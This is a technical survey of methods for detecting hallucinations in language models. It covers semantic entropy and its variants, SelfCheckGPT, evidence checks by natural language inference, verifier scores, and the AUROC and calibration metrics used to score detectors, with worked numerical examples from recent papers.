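# Detecting hallucinations in language models from semantic dispersion, retrieved evidence and verifier output

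## What a hallucination detector works from and how it is scored

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and selects one. This procedure does not check the result against the facts, so a model can produce a fluent, confident answer that is wrong. Researchers call such an answer a hallucination. Hallucination detection is the attempt to identify these answers automatically before anyone relies on them.

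A detector takes a question and an answer, sometimes with a source text, and returns a risk score. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets, defines the ideal detector as a function $G(Q, A)$ that equals 0 when answer $A$ agrees in meaning with a truthful response to question $Q$, and 1 otherwise. Real detectors give a graded score, so users must choose a threshold for flagging an answer.

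### False, or unsupported by the source

Suppose someone asks a model "What is the capital of Australia?" and supplies a page from a 1920 almanac, which names Melbourne because the federal parliament sat there until 1927. A detector that compares answers with the source should accept "Melbourne" and flag "Canberra", even though Canberra is the capital today. A detector that compares answers with present-day facts should do the opposite.

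"Hallucination" has two senses in current use, and *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how they arose. The term first described machine translations unrelated to the input sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to any passage that the document did not support, even a true one, and it widened to cover factual error as models became more capable. Liu and colleagues propose that every evaluation declare what it takes as the reference for truth and which reference takes precedence when two conflict. Each claim in an answer is then judged true, false or unknown, and a single false claim makes the answer a hallucination. *HalluLens* (2025) and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) instead separate hallucination from factuality, on the ground that factuality needs an outside authority while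 hallucination can mean a mismatch with the evidence the model was supposed to use.

Answers that add details missing from the reference are hard to label. If the model answers "Canberra, which lies inland" and the reference answer is just "Canberra", the extra detail is true but absent from the reference. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) instructs the judge not to mark an answer down for that alone. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), however, counts a correct statement as a hallucination if nothing in the training data supports it. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which labelling rule was used, even if the rule was applied correctly.

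Researchers also disagree about how to classify answers that admit doubt. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that "I'm not sure, perhaps Sydney" should be kept apart from hallucinations, because a reader who sees the doubt knows to check. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, and 4 said they had done so in their own work. Li and colleagues label explicit refusals ("I don't know") separately and drop them before computing results, but they do not tell the judge how to label a hedged guess.

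### What gets a score, and what the detector can see

A detector can score a token, a sentence, a single claim or the whole answer. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that names Haruki Murakami as winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature for novels about alienation and surrealism. The claim about the prize is false (Jon Fosse won), but the claim about the novels is true. A claim-level detector can flag the false claim alone, while an answer-level detector can only flag the whole answer.

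Finer units take more work to label. RAGTruth, a dataset of answers that models wrote from supplied texts, has human annotations down to the word. Li and colleagues labeled whole answers because they could not define smaller units consistently across summaries, computer code and the other tasks in their benchmark. A method that scores small units must also combine those scores. Averaging can hide one bad sentence among ten good ones, while taking the maximum can cause an otherwise sound answer to be flagged because of one odd sentence.

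Detectors also differ in how much access to the model they need. A black-box method uses only text. A white-box method also uses the token probabilities or the model's internal states (the numbers it computes to produce each token). Li and colleagues reserve "white-box" for methods that use internal states and call those based on probabilities "gray-box". The broader usage is adequate if one specifies which kind of access a method needs.

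Access to a model's token probabilities depends partly on the company that sells it. OpenAI's reference page for programmers, *Create chat completion*, notes that support for particular settings varies by model, especially among newer reasoning models. A thread on the company's user forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message for GPT-5 series models that reads "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a user on Google's forum reports that those two models don't return token probabilities, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash does. Models like these are black boxes to outsiders, who therefore cannot compute the likelihood scores described next.

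### Token likelihood and why it misleads

The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its $T$ tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Every token multiplies in another factor of at most one, so long answers look improbable whatever their content. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, and thirty give 0.04. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the length-normalised log-likelihood $\ell$, and perplexity is the exponential of its negative:

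$$\ell(y) = \frac{\log p(y \mid x)}{T}, \qquad \mathrm{PPL}(y) = \exp(-\ell(y))$$

A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1, and higher values mean less confidence. The two scores rank answers identically, with the sign reversed. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that normalising by length assumes long answers are no more uncertain than short ones, which is only sometimes roughly right.

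The average can hide one improbable token among many probable ones. Take a 20-token answer in which 19 tokens have probability 0.99 and one, a wrong year, has 0.1. Its perplexity is 1.13. A correct four-token answer with every token at 0.8 looks riskier, with a perplexity of 1.25. In *Lowest Span Confidence*, Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) try to fix this by scoring an answer on the pair of neighbouring words in which the model is least confident.

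A second problem is that a model divides its probability among different wordings of the same meaning. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with the capital of France. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy of these answers, $-\sum p \log p$, measures how spread out the distribution is and equals 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over wordings is still 0.94, even though the model now gives Paris a total probability of 0.9. Combining the two Paris answers before computing the entropy lowers it to 0.33.

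Refining a score based on token probabilities does not help when the model is confident and wrong. In one RAGTruth case that Qiao and colleagues examine, a question about how to bake hard-boiled eggs gets the answer to put them in an oven at 300 °F for 15 to 20 minutes, but the supplied passages contain no oven instructions. Human annotators marked the instructions as baseless, so the answer is a hallucination in the sense of "unsupported", whether or not the recipe works. Perplexity, computed with a Llama-2 model, placed the answer around the first percentile of risk, among the safest in its group.

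### Three other signals

In the earlier example about the capital of Australia, now without an almanac, someone asks a model the question ten times with random sampling switched on. The model answers "Canberra" six times, "Sydney" three times and "Melbourne" once.

Semantic dispersion is how much a model's repeated answers to the same question differ in meaning. One measure is semantic entropy, the entropy over groups of answers that share a meaning. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) instead turns each answer into a vector and averages the cosine distance between pairs. If the model wrongly answered "Sydney" all ten times, there would be no dispersion. A wrong answer that the model repeats across most samples is called a consistent error.

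Evidence compatibility is the degree to which a supplied or retrieved text supports an answer, rather than contradicting it or being irrelevant to it. A current encyclopedia entry on Canberra contradicts the answer "Sydney", while a page about the Sydney Opera House may be irrelevant to the question. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) gives a banking example in which a model states a central bank's policy rate as 4.25%, and the system retrieves a figure of 5.00% and flags the discrepancy. Outdated text can make this check wrong, as the almanac example shows.

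Verifier output is a model's judgement of whether an answer is correct, made without a source text. The prompt might be "Proposed answer: Sydney. Correct or incorrect?", and the risk score is one minus the probability the model gives to "Correct". The verifier can be the same model that wrote the answer, and then it may well make the same mistake again.

### Natural language inference

Measuring dispersion or evidence compatibility requires comparing the meanings of two texts, and many detectors do this with natural language inference (NLI). An NLI model takes a premise and a hypothesis and assigns probabilities to entailment, contradiction and neutral. With the premise "Canberra is the capital of Australia", the hypothesis "Australia's capital is Canberra" is an entailment, "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is a contradiction, and "Canberra has cold winters" is neutral because the premise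 does not determine whether it is true.

Kuhn and colleagues treat two sampled answers as having the same meaning only if each entails the other. "Canberra, in the south-east" entails "Canberra", for example, but "Canberra" does not entail the longer answer. They attach the question to each answer first, since "Paris." asserts nothing by itself. When they labelled 300 generated answers by hand, their NLI model agreed with their labels 92.7% of the time for TriviaQA (trivia questions) and 95.5% for CoQA (conversational questions about a passage). The answers came from OPT, a model family several generations old, and were mostly short, whereas long answers with several claims are harder to match.

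Checking an answer against a source requires testing entailment in only one direction, with the source as the premise. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) describes what this check can and cannot detect. If the document puts the Eiffel Tower in Paris and the summary puts it in Rome, an entailment check can find the contradiction. If a summary of an article about Paris adds that the city has Europe's largest rainforest, the article neither supports nor contradicts the claim, so the verdict should be neutral. A true addition would get the same verdict, so identifying the false one requires outside knowledge.

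### Scoring the detector

Hallucination detectors are usually scored by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. For example, two wrong answers might score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 and 0.6, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average.

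An AUROC below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to look safer than correct ones. For Llama-2-7B, Qiao and colleagues report an AUROC for perplexity of 0.82 on TriviaQA and 0.32 on CoQA. Both figures count an answer as correct if its embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, is close enough to that of a reference answer. On SQuAD, where the model answers from a passage, the same answers and perplexities give an AUROC of 0.39 under that rule and 0.48 when correctness depends on word overlap with the reference. Results also vary between newer models. Li and colleagues find that perplexity averages 0.76 over eight question-answering datasets with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.67 with Qwen3-8B.

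AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but a working system needs a threshold. In the worked case, flagging everything above 0.5 catches one of the two wrong answers and also flags one of the three correct ones, a false-positive rate of 33%. Raising the threshold to 0.7 reduces that rate to zero and still catches one wrong answer. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches both wrong answers and leaves the rate at 33%. When most answers are correct, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than there are real errors. If 950 of 1,000 answers are correct, a 10% rate produces 95 false alarms, while the detector can catch at most 50 errors.

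Qiao and colleagues scored RAGTruth answers with Llama-2 models and set a threshold that flagged 10% of correct answers. They looked separately at hallucinations whose perplexity was no higher than the median for correct answers. Perplexity caught none of these, which is unsurprising because the group was chosen for low perplexity. Its 7.7% detection rate on the remaining hallucinations is more damaging, because it means perplexity flagged wrong answers less often than correct ones. Their own word-pair score caught 9.4% of the low-perplexity group, which is also no better than flagging answers at random.

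Thresholds also transfer poorly between datasets. The same authors set a threshold on one question-answering dataset and applied it to three others, using four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of wrong answers caught and the share of correct answers let through. The word-pair score averaged 69% and semantic entropy 64%, compared with 50% for guessing.

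Calibration is a different property from ranking. A score that claims to be a probability is well calibrated if, among answers given 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. Expected calibration error sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}$ is the share of them that are correct, and $\mathrm{conf}$ is their mean confidence. Pesaranghader and Li give an example of a bin with mean confidence 0.92 and accuracy 0.75, a gap of 0.17. Each gap is weighted by the bin's share of all answers, so if this bin held a tenth of them, it would add 0.017.

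A detector can have a low calibration error but a poor AUROC, or the reverse. If 30% of answers are wrong and a detector gives every answer a risk of 0.3, its calibration error is zero and its AUROC is 0.5. Halving all of a detector's scores doesn't change its AUROC but can make its calibration much worse. Pesaranghader and Li recommend calibration error to address confident mistakes, which entropy misses. Calibration error can show that a model is overconfident in general, but computing it requires answers already marked right or wrong, and it doesn't identify which new answers are wrong.

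## Benchmark experiments on disagreement between sampled answers

Semantic entropy computes a risk score for a new question from the model's own repeated answers, so unlike calibration error, it requires no labelled answers. Most later measures of semantic dispersion use the same procedure with one step changed.

### Computing semantic entropy

The method first randomly samples $N$ answers to the same question from the model. The sampling temperature controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. Answers barely vary at temperatures near zero and become less accurate at high temperatures. Kuhn and colleagues got the best results at a temperature of 0.5 with the 30-billion-parameter OPT model on TriviaQA. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 and found that the details of sampling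 made little difference.

The algorithm then takes the answers one at a time and uses an NLI model to compare each with one member of every existing cluster. An answer joins a cluster if it and that member entail each other, and starts a new cluster if it matches none. Ten answers need at most 45 comparisons, each in two directions, and far fewer when most of them agree.

Comparing an answer with a single member of a cluster is safe only if A matches C whenever A matches B and B matches C. The judgments of NLI models sometimes fail to meet this condition. In *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026) counted the pairs that shared a cluster without entailing each other. On TriviaQA, the average was 0.006 such pairs per question for Llama-2-7B and 0.012 for Falcon-40B-Instruct, so the problem is rare when answers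 are short.

The last step is the entropy over the $K$ clusters, where $p_k$ is the share of cluster $k$:

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Suppose ten answers fall into clusters of five, three and two. The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.03 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The entropy would be 2.30, the maximum, if all ten answers had different meanings, and 0 if they were identical, whether right or wrong.

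Counting answers in this way makes semantic entropy a black-box method, which Farquhar and colleagues call the "discrete" version. The white-box version adds up the probabilities the model assigned to the answers in each cluster. Kuhn and colleagues then averaged $-\log p$ over the clusters with equal weight. For two clusters with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, that average is 1.20, whereas the entropy is 0.33. Farquhar and colleagues instead rescale the cluster probabilities to sum to one and weight each term by its own probability, as in the formula above.

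Semantic entropy scores the question rather than any particular answer. In the example with clusters of five, three and two answers, the risk is 1.03 whether the user received an answer from the largest cluster or the smallest.

### The first experiments, 2023 and 2024

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT models of 2.7 to 30 billion parameters on about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA. The prompts included the relevant passage for CoQA but no supporting passage for TriviaQA. An answer counted as correct if its Rouge-L score, which is based on the longest sequence of words it shares with the reference answer, was above 0.3.

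The largest model gave ten answers per question. On TriviaQA, these formed an average of 3.89 clusters when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. On CoQA, where the model was right 82% of the time, the averages were 1.77 and 1.27. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Counting the clusters gave 0.79 and 0.66, so most of the benefit on TriviaQA came from the clustering. Semantic entropy's advantage over length-normalised entropy grew with the number of samples.

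Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, applied the idea to single sentences in longer texts. They had GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and then drew 20 more versions of each. The risk score for sentence $r_i$ is its average disagreement $d$ with the sampled passages $S^1, \ldots, S^N$:

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} d(r_i, S^n)$$

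They tried five ways to measure disagreement. The most accurate was to ask a language model (gpt-3.5-turbo) whether each sampled passage supports the sentence, scoring "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1. If 16 of the 20 passages fail to support a sentence, its risk is 0.8. A cheaper variant uses the probability of contradiction from an NLI model:

$$d(r_i, S^n) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_e} + e^{z_c}}$$

Here $z_c$ and $z_e$ are the model's raw scores for contradiction and entailment. The formula drops the neutral class, so even a passage that never mentions the fact moves the score toward contradiction or entailment. The other three variants look for the most similar sentence in each sample, compare answers to automatically generated multiple-choice questions, or check how often each word appears across the samples.

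Annotators judged 73% of the 1,908 sentences at least partly false. Two annotators labelled 201 of the sentences and agreed substantially on which were true and which were false (Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Manakul and colleagues report the area under the precision–recall curve instead of AUROC. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are false, and recall is the share of false sentences that the detector flags. Random scoring gives an area equal to the share of false sentences, 73% here.

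| Signal | All false sentences | Seriously false sentences in partly sound passages |
|---|---|---|
| Random scoring | 73.0 | 29.7 |
| GPT-3's average token likelihood | 83.2 | 38.9 |
| GPT-3's least likely token | 87.5 | 35.9 |
| Disagreement, NLI | 92.5 | 45.2 |
| Disagreement, language model prompt | 93.4 | 53.2 |

The second column is the harder test because it leaves out passages that GPT-3 invented entirely. All scores are far lower there, although disagreement still outperforms token likelihood. Using another model to estimate the token probabilities worked badly. When LLaMA-30B's probabilities replaced GPT-3's, the score for the least likely token correlated negatively with human ratings of whole passages.

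With 20 samples, the prompt variant needs about 160 extra language model calls per passage, because a passage has about eight sentences and each is checked against every sample. Using four samples instead lowered the correlation with human ratings of whole passages only from 0.78 to 0.76.

Farquhar and colleagues focus on confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might sometimes say KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) links such behaviour to training that rewards fluent answers over admitting ignorance. Farquhar and colleagues exclude consistent errors, such as those learned from false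 training data.

The main experiment tested six models on five datasets. The models were Llama 2 Chat at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct at 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct at 7 billion. The datasets covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and school arithmetic, with 400 test questions from each. The models answered without the supporting passages, because they made too few mistakes to study when they had them. GPT-4 judged each answer against the reference, and GPT-3.5 did the entailment tests.

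Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations, compared with 0.691 for entropy without clustering. Showing the model the sampled alternatives and then asking whether its answer was true gave 0.698. A classifier trained on the model's internal states averaged 0.687, and it did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. The discrete version of semantic entropy, which doesn't use token probabilities, did about as well as the version that does.

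The clustering sometimes raised false alarms. Llama 2 Chat 70B correctly said that BSkyB launched its digital service in 1998, but some samples gave the full date, 1 October 1998. The entailment test put the year and the full date in separate clusters, which made a consistent model look uncertain.

These figures count every wrong answer as a positive case, including consistent errors, which semantic entropy is not designed to find. Farquhar and colleagues therefore call the figures a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. They also argue that confabulations must be a principal type of error, since the trained classifier could in principle catch other kinds and still did worse than semantic entropy. That inference is weak because the classifier was trained on only 400 examples per dataset and may have done worse because it was poor at detecting errors. Testing the claim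 directly would require counting the wrong answers that show no disagreement.

### Paragraphs with many claims

Two generated biographies of the same person may each contain a dozen claims, agreeing on some and differing on others. Regenerating the biography sentence by sentence doesn't solve this, because one version may cover the person's family where another covers their career. The disagreement would then reflect the order of the facts rather than the model's uncertainty about them.

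Farquhar and colleagues use a language model to split the paragraph into separate claims. For each claim, the language model writes six questions that the claim could answer. The original model answers each question three times. The method computes semantic entropy over the three answers plus the original claim, and averages over the six questions. If more than half of the answers to a question contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the method sets the entropy for that question to the maximum.

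For example, a model may claim that someone was born in 1932. If three new answers all say 1935, the clusters, counting the original claim, have sizes one and three, and the entropy is 0.56. If two of the new answers say 1932 and one says 1935, the entropy is again 0.56, although the majority now supports the claim. The score shows that the model is unsure of the birth year, but not whether most of the answers agree with the claim.

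The paper tests semantic entropy on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people with Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. Of 150 claims checked by hand, 45 were false. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, with or without showing it the alternative answers. When more than about a fifth of the claims were rejected, however, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate if GPT-4 had been shown the alternatives. Forty-five errors about 21 people is a small sample for either comparison. The paper identifies badly targeted questions as the main source of mistakes in the procedure.

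### Answers that partly agree

Clustering forces a yes-or-no decision on answers that may be only partly alike, as with "1998" and "1 October 1998". Kernel Language Entropy, which Nikitin and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the degree of similarity. It puts the similarities between all pairs of answers into a matrix $K$, scaled so that its diagonal sums to one, and computes the von Neumann entropy:

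$$\mathrm{VNE}(K) = -\mathrm{Tr}(K \log K) = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix. For two answers with similarity $s$, they are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. Identical answers therefore give an entropy of 0 and unrelated ones give 0.69, as with clustering. A similarity of 0.5 gives 0.56, whereas clustering can only give 0 or 0.69.

Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues compared this method with semantic entropy on four question-answering datasets, using five short answers per question. With Llama-2-7B, the two methods differed by less than 0.01 AUROC on every dataset. With Falcon-40B-Instruct, the largest gain was 0.013, on Natural Questions (questions people typed into Google). The margins of error were about 0.03, so these results show no clear benefit. Very short answers may leave little partial agreement to measure.

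Nearest-neighbour entropy also avoids fixed clusters. It estimates the spread from how close each answer lies to the others. SINdex (Semantic Inconsistency Index) keeps the clusters but multiplies each cluster's share by the average similarity of its members:

$$p'_k = p_k \cdot \overline{\mathrm{sim}}_k, \qquad \mathrm{SINdex} = -\sum_k p'_k \log p'_k$$

SINdex gives ten answers in one cluster with an average similarity of 0.9 a score of 0.09 instead of 0. In *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) tested SINdex on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which answered without writing out its reasoning. SINdex reached an AUROC of 0.84 on TriviaQA, against 0.81 for semantic entropy, and both reached 0.86 on SQuAD.

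### Meanings that the sample missed

Five or ten samples can easily miss a meaning that the model produces once in twenty tries, and the estimated semantic entropy is then too low. One correction estimates the semantic alphabet size, which is the number of distinct meanings the model would produce if sampled indefinitely.

The estimate borrows a method that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed for unseen events, and that ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species. If $n_1$ of the $N$ answers have a meaning that appears only once, then roughly a fraction $n_1/N$ of the model's probability lies on meanings that haven't appeared yet. Dividing the number of observed clusters by the fraction already covered gives:

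$$\hat{K} = \frac{K}{1 - n_1/N} = \frac{KN}{N - n_1}$$

If ten sampled answers fall into four clusters by meaning, and two of those clusters contain only one answer each, the observed meanings cover about 80% of the probability. The estimated number of meanings is then 4 / 0.8 = 5, which implies one not yet seen. If every answer has a different meaning, the denominator is zero and the estimate is undefined. If all ten answers agree, the estimate is 1 even when they are all wrong, so it can't detect a consistent error.

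Evidential Semantic Entropy uses token probabilities for the same purpose. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues illustrate it with the question of whose coronation William Walton wrote the march *Crown Imperial* for. In their first scenario, "George VI" has a total probability of 0.5, and "Queen Elizabeth II", "Queen Elizabeth" and "Edward VIII" have 0.1 each. The remaining 0.2 belongs to answers the sample missed. In the second scenario, every sampled answer has half that probability, so the missed answers have a total of 0.6. Semantic entropy is 1.07 nats in both scenarios because it rescales the sampled answers' probabilities to sum to one.

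The new method leaves the probabilities as they are and assigns the missing part to the set of all possible meanings, $\Theta$. A vague answer such as "Queen Elizabeth" gets its own small set, containing Elizabeth II and any other Queen Elizabeth. The method then divides the mass $m(A)$ of each set $A$ equally among its members:

$$P(\theta) = \sum_{A \ni \theta} \frac{m(A)}{|A|}, \qquad \mathrm{EVSE} = -\sum_{\theta \in \Theta} P(\theta) \log P(\theta)$$

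There are five possible meanings, including one for "anything else". The probability of George VI is 0.5 + 0.2/5 = 0.54 in the first scenario and 0.25 + 0.6/5 = 0.37 in the second. The entropy rises from 1.27 to 1.52 nats, as it should when more of the distribution is unseen.

The 40 experiments paired each of ten Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models with four datasets. The proposed method beat each of seven alternatives significantly more often than chance, though its lead over Kernel Language Entropy was not significant among instruction-tuned models. The gains were small. On TriviaQA, the method raised AUROC from 0.82 to 0.83 for Llama-2-7B and from 0.79 to 0.80 for Falcon-40B-Instruct. The missing probability alone, without clustering, did slightly better than the full method on Natural Questions and arithmetic problems with Llama-2-7B, but worse on all four datasets with Falcon-40B-Instruct.

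When asked who created the fictional Sergeant Cuff, a question from TriviaQA, Falcon-40B-Instruct answered Charles Dickens instead of Wilkie Collins. Semantic entropy was 0 because the sampled answers all had the same meaning. Evidential Semantic Entropy was 0.47, compared with 0.28 for a question that the model answered correctly and just as consistently. The probability of unseen answers can therefore hint at an error even when the sampled answers agree. The method requires token probabilities and suits only short answers, because any long answer has a tiny probability, which leaves nearly all the probability to unseen answers.

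### Rephrased and ambiguous questions

A model may repeat an answer because of how the question is worded. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, have the model produce three paraphrases of each question and sample eight answers to each. They compute one entropy over all the answers:

$$\mathrm{SRE} = -\sum_{C} \frac{|C|}{24} \log \frac{|C|}{24}$$

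where $|C|$ is the number of the 24 answers in cluster $C$. They also replace the plain entailment test. Their clustering first merges exact matches, then answers with very similar embeddings, and then pairs that an NLI model accepts, before rechecking the borderline cases.

On 500 TriviaQA questions, the combination of the new clustering and paraphrasing reached an AUROC of 0.89 with Qwen3-14B and 0.87 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 0.82 and 0.83 for semantic entropy. Paraphrasing added 0.05 over the clustering alone with Qwen, but only 0.001 with Llama. On SQuAD with the passage supplied, paraphrasing slightly lowered the Llama result, from 0.73 with the clustering alone to 0.71.

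Answers can also differ because the question has several correct ones. "Who played Spider-Man?" depends on the film, and the right reaction is to ask which one. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Volume*, try to detect such questions before the model answers. They have Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 20 expanded versions of a question, turn each into an embedding vector of length one, and place the vectors in the columns of a matrix $V$. After reducing the number of dimensions they compute:

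$$\log \det\left(V^\top V + \epsilon I\right), \qquad \epsilon = 10^{-10}$$

Without the small term $\epsilon I$, the determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span. For two vectors with cosine similarity $s$, it equals $1 - s^2$, which is 0.75 when $s = 0.5$ and 0.19 when $s = 0.9$. Vectors that point in similar directions span little volume, which suggests that the question has one reading.

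The method classified 58.0% of the questions correctly on CLAMBER and 55.7% on AmbigQA, two benchmarks in which half of the questions are ambiguous. Guessing would get 50%, and ChatGPT with a step-by-step prompt got 57.3% on CLAMBER. The method's F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) were 0.69 and 0.68, only slightly above the 0.67 that labelling every question ambiguous would score. These results give little reason to rely on the measure for finding ambiguous questions.

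The log-volume score did better on sampled answers. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 20 answers per question, its AUROC was 0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.69 on SQuAD, compared with 0.74 and 0.65 for semantic entropy. Exact repetition has a very large effect on the score. Two answers with a similarity of 0.9 have a log volume of −1.7, while two identical ones have about −22, a value set entirely by $\epsilon$. On short factual questions, where models often repeat themselves word for word, the score may largely reflect the number of distinct strings.

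### Answers that all agree

When all the sampled answers to a question fall into one cluster, semantic entropy is 0, so it cannot rank those questions against each other. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such answers are wrong. When Qwen3-8B gave consistent answers, 44% were wrong on a Chinese factual benchmark and 25% on TriviaQA. For Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B, the shares were 23% and 14%.

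Their remedy uses logits, the raw scores that a model computes for each possible token before it converts them to probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between logits. Two tokens with logits of 10 and 8 get probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do two tokens with logits of 2 and 0. Ma and colleagues argue that the lost magnitude carries information, because logits tend to be higher on material like the training data. For an answer in cluster $C$ they compute:

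$$U = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i \in C} \frac{1}{T_i} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} -z_{i,t}$$

Here $n$ is the number of samples, $T_i$ is the length of answer $i$, and $z_{i,t}$ is the logit of its token at position $t$. High logits and a large cluster both lower the risk.

When all the sampled answers to a question fall into one cluster, semantic entropy is zero, so its AUROC on these questions is 0.5. On the same questions, Semantic Energy had an AUROC of 0.67 on the Chinese benchmark and 0.62 on TriviaQA with Qwen3-8B, and 0.59 and 0.66 with ERNIE. These scores are better than chance but still weak. Across all questions, Semantic Energy's AUROC was 0.03 to 0.06 higher than that of semantic entropy.

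These tests compared the method only with semantic entropy. Since semantic entropy is constant on single-cluster questions, any score with some relation to correctness would beat it there, perhaps including perplexity. The method also relies on the magnitude of the logits, which training does not directly fix, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that logits behave like a measure of confidence only because of side effects of how networks are initialised and regularised.

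### Reasoning traces

Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Wang and colleagues give an example in which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was asked for the headquarters city of a multinational company founded by Robert Smith. Three of its four answers were New York, but each reasoning trace reached that answer through a different company: the advertising firm Ogilvy, the brokerage Smith Barney, and a company called "Smith & Nance". These differences suggest that the model was guessing even though the answers agreed.

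Their method, RACE (Reasoning and Answer Consistency Evaluation), adds four scores with equal weight:

$$S_{\mathrm{RACE}} = S_{\mathrm{AA}} + S_{\mathrm{CA}} + S_{\mathrm{CC}} + S_{\mathrm{Coh}}$$

$S_{\mathrm{AA}}$ is the SINdex score of the sampled answers. $S_{\mathrm{CC}}$ measures how strongly the sampled traces contradict the steps of the main trace, and $S_{\mathrm{CA}}$ measures how poorly the main trace predicts the sampled answers. $S_{\mathrm{Coh}}$ is the share of names and other entities in the full trace that disappear when a separate 8-billion-parameter model condenses it to its essential steps. The method compares these condensed traces because the originals contain many false starts.

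Wang and colleagues tested seven reasoning models on four datasets with five samples per question. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, RACE scored 0.78 with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, compared with 0.75 for SINdex alone and 0.55 for semantic entropy. With the full DeepSeek-R1 model, RACE scored only 0.01 higher than SINdex. On SQuAD with QwQ-32B, semantic entropy scored higher than RACE, with 0.80 against 0.77.

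Most of the new information comes from comparing the traces. Used alone on HotpotQA, $S_{\mathrm{CC}}$ scored between 0.75 and 0.80 on the five models tested, and it matched the full method with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. $S_{\mathrm{Coh}}$ alone scored between 0.51 and 0.57, close to chance. On one test machine, generating and scoring the extra samples took only 49% longer than producing a single answer because the samples ran in parallel. Sampling took up most of that time, which has prompted work on estimating semantic entropy with less computation.

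### Dispersion inside the network

Some white-box detectors measure dispersion within a single answer. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents every token as a vector called a hidden state. D2HScore, from Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *D2HScore*, measures how far the hidden states $h_l^t$ of an answer's $T$ tokens lie from their average $c_l$ in layer $l$:

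$$D_l = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_l^t - c_l \rVert_2$$

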